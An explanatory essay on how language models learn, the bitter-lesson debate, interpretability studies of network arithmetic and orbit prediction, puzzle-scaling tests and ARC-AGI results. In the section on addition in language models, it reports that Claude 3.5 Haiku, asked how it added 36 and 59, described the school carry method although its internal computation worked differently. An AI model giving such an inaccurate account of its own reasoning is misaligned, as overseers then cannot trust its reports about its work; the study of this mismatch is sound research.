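A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text, a task that belongs to no particular domain. A token is a word or part of a word. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. This number is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The process repeats over trillions of tokens.

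Predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge. The next word in a recipe depends on how people cook, the next move in a printed chess game depends on the position, and the last line of a calculation depends on arithmetic. Nobody has to label these texts by domain or write a separate objective for each.

After this stage, the model can continue a text plausibly but is not very good at solving problems. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program compares the final answers with the correct one. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the successful ones. Because the model learns from results,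 as AlphaZero does, it can find methods that were not in its training text.

But this stage only works if the model succeeds occasionally. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so in practice it would never get a reward. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even a game between two very weak players usually has a simple, checkable result, and some end in checkmate. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that imitating human text gives language models the start they need. He also points out that the rewards contain little information, since a solution may be tens of thousands of tokens long and the model learns only whether it was right.

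Language models can also learn from the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists 4 → 9, 7 → 15 and 10 → 21 and asks for the number that goes with 12, a model can work out that the rule is to double the number and add one, and answer 25. A user can also describe an invented card game in a paragraph and ask the model for a move.

Developers did not program this ability. According to Patel, it emerged because training rewarded models for processing long sequences. That is plausible, since texts are full of tables, lists and arguments whose later parts follow the pattern of the earlier ones. A model can better predict the tenth row of an unfamiliar table if it works out the pattern from the first nine. Researchers only partly understand how the network does this.

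Training adapted AlphaZero to chess, and DeepMind had to repeat the training for Go. With in-context learning, a language model can do some of the adapting when it is given the task, although it may just be selecting a method that it learned in training.

### What people still supply

The work that remains for people differs between AlphaZero and a language model:

| | AlphaZero | Language model |
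|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A network for grids, plus tree search | A network for sequences of tokens |
| Input and output | A separate encoding for each game | The same tokens for every task |
| Rules of the task | Programmed into the search | In the training text or the prompt |
| Data | None from people | Trillions of tokens, mostly of human text |
| Rewards | The result of the game | Checks and ratings that people set up |
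| Trained networks | One per game | One for all tasks |

One network can handle many domains partly because people already describe those domains in text. A chess move, a proof and a tax question can all be written this way, so a new task doesn't require a new encoding. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that in early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led one platform's rankings for chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf.

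The largest human contribution to a language model is its training data. AlphaZero's designers left out everything people knew about chess strategy, while a language model's training text contains opening manuals, textbooks and worked solutions to a vast number of problems. The model still relies on human knowledge, but people no longer have to select the right knowledge for each task.

### How good are language models at chess?

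Chess makes it possible to compare general-purpose models with specialised programs, because both can play the same game. Players' strength is measured in Elo points. A player who is 400 points ahead of an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. These are some ratings from 2026:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3,653 |
| DeepMind's chess-only network, without search | 2,895 |
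| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,869 |

The two upper figures come from *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026). Gemini's rating, the highest of 265 entries on a leaderboard for reasoning models, comes from Doroshenko (2026), *AI Benchmark Digest*. The lists use different opponents and conditions, so the gaps between ratings are approximate. If the scales matched, Gemini would score about one point in 29,000 games against Stockfish.

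As recently as 2024, according to the leaderboard *LLM Chess*, most language models could barely compete with an opponent that moved at random, often because they tried illegal moves or could not finish off a won game. By 2025 the better reasoning models were strong enough to be rated against a chess engine.

Language models have done less well on other tests. In *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026), 13 models played over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that appear nowhere else, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 of them. Five people rated 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. These results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may well do better.

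It would be wrong to treat the whole gap as the price of generality. DeepMind's chess-only network is a transformer, the same type of network as most language models, and it plays at about grandmaster level without any search. So the architecture is not what holds language models back. They have had far less practice at chess, and their developers have had little reason to give them more. Stockfish also has the advantage of a search that examines millions of positions a second. (It is no longer a purely hand-written program, either, because its developers have replaced its old evaluation function with a small trained network.)

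Queen, a model by three researchers at Princeton, gets almost all of its chess ability from specialised training. It combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network reads the board, and the language model writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen has a rating of 2,697. Without the network, the language model is rated 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. The network alone reaches 2,987, so adding the ability to explain moves lowered the rating by about 300 points.

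General-purpose models can also make up for weak play by writing a specialised program. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives models an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and they can improve it after practice games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The person who answered the sceptic in 2013 had described this design work as the human's part.

### The bitter lesson

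Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the history of AI supports designing learners instead of solutions. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually win by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and a simpler method that relies on search and learning overtakes their programs. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers' knowledge of a domain grows far more slowly.

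Sutton drew examples from several fields. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. In Go, decades of work on human strategy proved irrelevant once programs could search and learn on a large scale.

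His account of Deep Blue is less convincing. The machine relied on a great deal of human chess knowledge as well as on speed, yet he presented its victory as a defeat for researchers who wanted to use such knowledge. AlphaZero is a much better example because it beat a program of this type without any of that knowledge.

Sutton concluded that people should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to detect an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training procedure, collect the images and label them. Brooks argued that labelling millions of pictures puts as much human knowledge into a system as programming it directly would.

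Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had not learned to recognise colours reliably in different light. Brooks also thought that researchers should count the full cost of a method, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

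Brooks is right that people are still involved, but it matters how widely their contributions apply. A network designed to detect objects anywhere in a picture can learn to recognise tumours as well as traffic signs, whereas the knowledge of king safety built into Deep Blue is useful only in chess. AlphaZero's type of network also worked for both Go and chess, although its designers thought it suited Go better because a queen in chess can cross the whole board in one move. Labels for traffic signs, however, are specific to one task.

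*SQ12. Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, written in 2021 by a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), took a position between the two. It noted that researchers still chose different architectures for different jobs, such as transformers for language and convolutional networks for images. It also suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending because models were becoming too large and expensive. This forecast was wrong, as models kept growing and transformers spread from language to many other types of data, including images.

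### Sutton's objection to language models

Many people regard language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, since they improved so much with more computation. Sutton does not entirely agree, and said in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) that they are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as AlphaZero overtook programs based on human expertise.

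Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. A robot that pushes a cup off a table can observe whether its prediction was right, whereas in ordinary text prediction the model's output can only be compared with the word somebody wrote. Sutton also says that language models have no real goal, and therefore no standard by which one response is better than another.

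Patel replied that the difference is less clear. Predicting the next token can be seen as a very short form of reinforcement learning, with a reward after every token. More importantly, language models are now also trained extensively on tasks with correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. Imitation makes that training possible, and the resulting models need not be limited to what people know. AlphaGo started with human games and still became better than any human player. Another response, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism, in which he claims language models can never do something because they lack some supposedly necessary property, even when they visibly do it.

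Sutton's point about goals applies to text prediction, but it is hard to defend for a model trained on whether its answers are right. In the interview he accepted that mathematics is different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world. The AI proof of the unique games conjecture supports Patel here, since no human text contained a proof.

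The objection is stronger where nobody has written a checker. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but rely on a finite supply of human text. His colleague Javed doubts that artificial training data will solve this problem, because experts have to decide which data are good. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. People would have to understand the task well before they could generate suitable data, whereas a drone could learn from its own flights without waiting for people to reach that understanding.

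Sutton's other main complaint is that a language model's weights don't change while people use it. A model that works out the quirks of a company's accounts during a long conversation has to start again in the next one, unless it or someone else has saved notes. Patel agrees that this is a serious gap, though he thinks much longer contexts, or letting models train themselves on what they have seen, might close it. He also thinks that if language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they build to succeed them will almost certainly follow Sutton's ideas.

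## What procedures trained networks have learned

Programmers do not write the methods that trained networks use. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and simply reading them does not show whether it adds 36 and 59 by a procedure that works for any pair or by recalling the sum from its training text. The difference matters for generality because recalled sums do not help with pairs that were missing from the training text. Researchers have tried to determine which method a network uses by testing it on unusual inputs and examining its internal computations.

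### The lookup-table argument

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of testing from outside can settle whether a machine is intelligent. He described a machine that takes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and with a person and tries to tell them apart. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would answer. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it.

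The machine would pass, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. But if people gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he thought its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents.

An obvious objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block considered an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. That would allow 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Amending the definition to exclude machines that need such enormous resources would concede that a machine's inner workings matter.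 *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even the logical argument and attributes the machine's fault to its use of language rather than its inner processes.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine that memorises its answers could keep up a conversation. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits of information a second, so the machine's table of answers has to grow about 100,000-fold for each extra second. Even a machine that stored one bit in every Planck volume (about 4 × 10^−105 cubic metres) would run out after about 27 seconds, because a larger machine could not fetch answers from its outer parts in time. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber concluded that memorising machines are no objection to the Turing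 test.

Block's argument still works against the definition he was attacking, but Shieber's is more useful for judging real computers. A program that converses sensibly for an hour cannot be looking up whole conversations. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), discusses a natural inference from this, that we could explain how a compact program passes the test only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He found this interesting but was reluctant to say whether such a program would be conscious.

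The argument from size does not rule out a lookup table for small tasks. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and would fit in less than two megabytes. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter language model take up about 16 gigabytes, which is ample room for the table. There are also many possibilities between a complete table and a general algorithm, such as Block's own suggestion of a machine with a smaller stock of conversations and a "bag of tricks" for the rest. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out which of these it uses.

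### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole procedure that a small network learned for addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

At first the network memorised its training data, soon getting nearly all of those pairs right but most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

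The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. It used five different scales, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the calculation at frequency 14 goes as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle, with every unit worth 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°.
2. Add the angles, which gives 210.3°. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, so it does this with the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines.
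3. Compare the result with the angle of every possible answer, and give each answer the cosine of the difference as its score. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 scores 1, the maximum.

One frequency is not enough, because 45 has nearly the same angle as 37 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five. If they count equally, three of the possible answers do as follows:

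| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer matches perfectly at every frequency. Whole turns do not affect the calculation, so the network never has to subtract 113.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong because the researchers tested how removing frequencies affected the network's performance. The network did no better than chance without the five key frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead.

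They also found that the trigonometric method had developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Training constantly pushed the weights to be small, which eventually removed the memorised answers. So the same network first held something like Block's table and later an algorithm. Its answers to the training pairs were correct in both periods, so only testing it on new pairs or examining its internals could reveal the change.

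Later research suggests that researchers can easily miss an algorithm if they look for it in the wrong way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different designs or training settings share a single abstract algorithm for addition, although their methods had seemed quite different. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that multiplication had looked even messier because researchers were analysing it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with the right tool revealed a simple method, in which the network converts multiplication into addition.

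Adding exponents gives the product of two nonzero numbers modulo 7. The first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the seventh power, which is 3 again. This is correct, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

These networks learned their methods in training, but the methods are as task-specific as Zeller's hand-designed calendar formula. The adding network can only add modulo 113. Its training shows that a network can learn a true algorithm, at least when it is trained on a single task.

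### Addition in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect it to learn a neat method. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and followed how some features activate others.

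To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, using a feature that acts as an entry in a memorised table and links "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which matches how people describe addition in text but not what had happened inside the model.

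The same table entry was active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used the entry to predict it. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Another text was a list of astronomical measurements in which the model had to work out when an observation ended. The model can use this small piece of memorised knowledge in many domains.

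In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached the more sceptical conclusion that the models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation. They gave four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, problems such as 226 − 68 and studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Many neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded to even numbers, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits.

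In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the answers right. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The model still solved most of these problems because several other rules also supported each answer. When it made mistakes, the relevant rules together gave the correct answer too little support, even though there were slightly more of them than for the problems it got right.

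A set of heuristics may be more systematic than the word suggests. Suppose one rule limits an answer to numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers that end in 8, and a third to numbers from 140 to 165. Each rule allows several answers, but only 158 satisfies all three. Claude's method for 36 + 59 would likewise be a correct algorithm if its rough sum were always within four of the true sum, because the true sum would then be the closest number with the right last digit. Whether a set of rules amounts to an algorithm depends on how precise the rules are and whether they cover every case. The Llama model fell short of that standard, since it got some sums wrong even within the range the researchers tested.

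Nikankin and colleagues point out two limits of their study. They chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the network. Their models also process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the school method of working digit by digit hard to apply.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code. A shared core of neurons handled all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. This is good evidence that the models' arithmetic rules are not tied to a format, but weaker evidence about how the models calculate, because the copied activity already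 contained information about the right answer.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers, with the model Qwen3-4B. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to know what to carry before it has written the digits further right. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the ones column to 11. Seen from the hundreds column, the amount to carry is

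14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

which rounds down to 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 6, and the full answer is 651.

The model's inner activity reflected both the column sum and this continuous amount. The researchers attribute its mistakes to slight noise in its estimate of the amount. An error of 0.03 does no harm at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can turn a 1 into a 2. The mistakes did cluster near such thresholds, and they were usually off by one. When the model wrote the wrong digit, a simple program could often still read the correct one from its activity. The model seems to carry out a general procedure imprecisely. A table of remembered sums would not produce this pattern of errors, and it could not cover the roughly 10^30 possible problems.

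*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem. The studies looked at different models, number lengths and ways of splitting numbers into tokens, so their results may all be right. They mostly examined answers that a model gave at once. Modern models can write out their working first, and a model that adds by rough rules in a single step may follow the school method correctly when it does so.

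### Predicting orbits

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the law that scientists would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. To see what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of information about the forces on planets and had it predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, its predictions should have followed his law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A program that searches for formulas found that the network's predictions followed a nonsensical law instead.

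*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and his co-authors had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more closely related than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its representation of space was still imprecise, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate forces.

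Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. The researchers tested how accurately they could read various quantities from a network's activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

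| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the orbit | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Errors in long predictions | Larger | Smaller |

Given a long history of positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. Kepler published this description of planetary motion nearly 80 years before Newton explained it. The ellipse is a real regularity, and for a single planet with noisy data it gives better predictions than Newton's method. But it would be little use for a spacecraft that fires its engine, whereas Newton's method could handle that case by adding the engine's force.

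The two studies show that a network tends to learn whatever works best for the predictions it has to make, so a test for one law can miss a different law that the network learned. The later study also required more human help than it might seem. The researchers already knew from Newton's mechanics that two positions were enough, and they knew which quantities to look for.

### The Illusion of Thinking

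Another way to test whether a network has learned an algorithm is to make a problem longer without changing its rules. Someone who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs also knows how to solve it with ten. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others, including a river crossing, to compare reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. For example, they compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its direct-answering model, V3.

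On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on medium-difficulty puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Telling the models the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Many readers took these results to mean that the models had only imitated reasoning.

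*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the models' failures to the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted them as failures. The reply also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than a model could write, and that models could instead write a short program that solves them.

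The point about the river crossings is correct, but the point about length is only partly right. With 15 discs, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that would take over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at about ten discs, where the 1,023 moves take only about 10,000 tokens.

A small error rate on each move could explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model knows the right method but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each move wrong. It would complete the 127 moves for seven discs 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten discs 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for twelve discs less than 2% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the method is the same throughout. The calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake, whereas a person moving real discs usually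 would.

*LEAD* (2026) tries to separate these explanations. It gives models the best strategy and has them write the position after every move, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from carrying out a right one badly. It also uses a puzzle about swapping two rows of draughts, whose solutions lengthen much more slowly as pieces are added. With ten pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 120 moves, compared with 1,023 for the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. In one version, the model is given only the current position and makes a single move, so it does not have to keep track of a long history.

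*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's design to nine families of puzzles. The models it tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which can complete much longer tasks.

### Would people pass?

Human arithmetic would also look rather untidy if examined the same way. To work out 36 + 59, one person might add 60 and take away 1, while another adds the tens and the ones separately. Nearly everyone relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as Claude does, and people often forget to carry. Few people could add three ten-digit numbers in their heads, or recite 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if they had no discs to look at.

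A description of how a sum was done is weak evidence of the method used, whether it comes from a person or a model. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how human brains work. Researchers can switch off chosen neurons in a network and run the same problem again, which they can't do with a person, so in this respect they have better evidence about how a small language model adds than about how a person does.

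People do much better with pencil and paper, which let them apply the school method to numbers of any length and check the result. Aaronson asked whether using these tools should count as part of a person's ability if using a computer would not, and what the "unaided" human mind can compute. He mentioned research by Andrew Drucker that used a collection of stock photographs as extra memory for mental calculations.

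It is fair to compare a model's immediate answers with a person's mental arithmetic, and the answers it gives after writing out its steps with a person's work on paper. Quick answers based on a mix of memory and rules of thumb do not count against general intelligence in people, so they are weak evidence against it in a network. Failing to carry out a known method, even with room to write and a chance to correct mistakes, would be much stronger evidence.

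## Tests with unfamiliar puzzles and games

A network's training text is full of addition, so how it adds is weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Since 2019, researchers have tested this more directly with collections of puzzles and games, each puzzle or game having its own rule. AI systems failed most of them for years but solved nearly all of them by the end of 2026. People still disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the systems and how much to the people who set them up.

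### Skill and intelligence

The best-known of these tests come from François Chollet. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. For example, two people may play a card game equally well even though one learned it in three evenings and the other in three years. Testing them on a new game would probably reveal the difference in how efficiently they learn.

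A program may do well only because people have already solved the problem for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, built a program that only has to replay moves people had already worked out. It scores 95.3% on 25 small video games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Zeller's calendar formula is a less obvious example, since it gives the correct weekday for every date without having learned anything.

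Efficiency is essential to the definition. Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that brute force could solve any task without intelligence, given unlimited resources. Levin's universal search comes close to doing so. The Foundation therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

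### A typical puzzle

Chollet's first collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, where ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", followed by a new "before". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them down, or removing everything except the largest structure. A very easy puzzle about the largest structure might go like this:

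| | Shapes before | Shape left after | "Keep the blue shape" | "Keep the largest shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Blue (9 cells), red (4), green (2) | Blue | Fits | Fits |
| Pair 2 | Blue (3 cells), red (7), green (5) | Red | Does not fit | Fits |
| Test | Blue (2 cells), yellow (8), red (6) | ? | | Yellow |

Most people would draw the yellow shape within seconds. A program that had only learned which colours are kept would have no basis for an answer, because the examples contain no yellow. Random guessing would almost certainly fail, since every cell has to be right and there are 10^100 ways to fill a 10 × 10 grid with ten colours.

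Every task has a different rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance, and each task gives only a handful of examples, far too few for ordinary deep learning. To keep the tasks fair, the rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from March 2025, usually combines several rules in one task and leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve. On average, people spend about 30 seconds on a task from ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

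### From brute force to training on the spot

The first ARC competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of a hidden set of tasks by brute-force search over hand-written operations, such as "mirror the grid", "crop to the largest shape" or "turn red into blue". This type of program tries each operation alone, then every sequence of two, and so on, until some sequence turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million of four, so the program can only search short sequences.

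Such a program finds the rule for each task by itself, which Deep Blue never had to do. But it can only find rules that are short combinations of operations its author chose with ARC in mind. Programs like this led the field for the next three years.

Language models removed the need for a fixed library, because they could write any program. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used a language model to write and refine thousands of candidate programs per task. The method solved 43% of the tasks in a private ARC-AGI-1 set and cost $40,000.

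Test-time training, the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, adjusts a network's weights separately for each task. The system typically makes extra examples by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the task's example pairs, trains on them briefly, and then produces its answer. Three pairs in eight orientations give 24 examples before any recolouring. Systems of this kind reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize (2024), the record before the competition was 33%. Because the training happens after the system receives the task, the technique blurs the distinction between methods learned in training and methods worked out while solving a task.

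People can still prepare such a system for ARC in particular. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition by generating artificial puzzles, training a fairly small language model on them, and training it further at test time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task. By contrast, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a network on a single puzzle, with no other data. ARC Prize reports scores of 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 for this method.

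AlexNot, Case and Danger's program, has no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a task's examples. In the puzzle above, a program could store the two finished grids, but "keep the largest shape" is a much shorter description of how to produce them. Solomonoff's predictor also favors short programs. AlexNot makes the search practical by evolving its candidate programs and using pattern-matchers for basic concepts as a guide.

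AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three in the 2025 competition, but those teams were tested on a different, private set of tasks. AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard when combined with NVARC's system, so it apparently solves some tasks that NVARC's system misses. Its designers do not recommend a return to programs without neural networks. They had to supply the pattern-matchers, although a version for scientific data rediscovered known differential equations from noisy measurements.

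In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with a score of 91.25%. According to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, her system ran without internet access, used open-source AI and finished ahead of more than 3,500 other teams. Four teams passed 85%, which no team had done before.

| System | Test | Score | What it used |
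|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | Search over hand-written operations |
| Test-time training, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | A network that trains again on each task |
| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | Artificial puzzles and test-time training |
| AlexNot, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | Search for short programs, with hand-written pattern-matchers |
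| Chen, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Open-source AI, run offline |

By then general-purpose models had done even better. ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What a high score can hide

Cognizant's researchers trained a network of only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, in a little over four hours on a single graphics chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers had designed it around the test, for example by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids. The network cannot hold a conversation or play chess, so a good score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general intelligence in any broad sense.

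A similar objection came up in December 2025, when the company Poetiq built a solver around GPT-5.2. The solver has the model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks it and fixes any errors. According to The Decoder, one observer objected that this method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use.

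General-purpose models may also have had more practice than it appears. ARC's files store colours as digits. The Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that did not mention ARC or which colour each digit stood for, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data.

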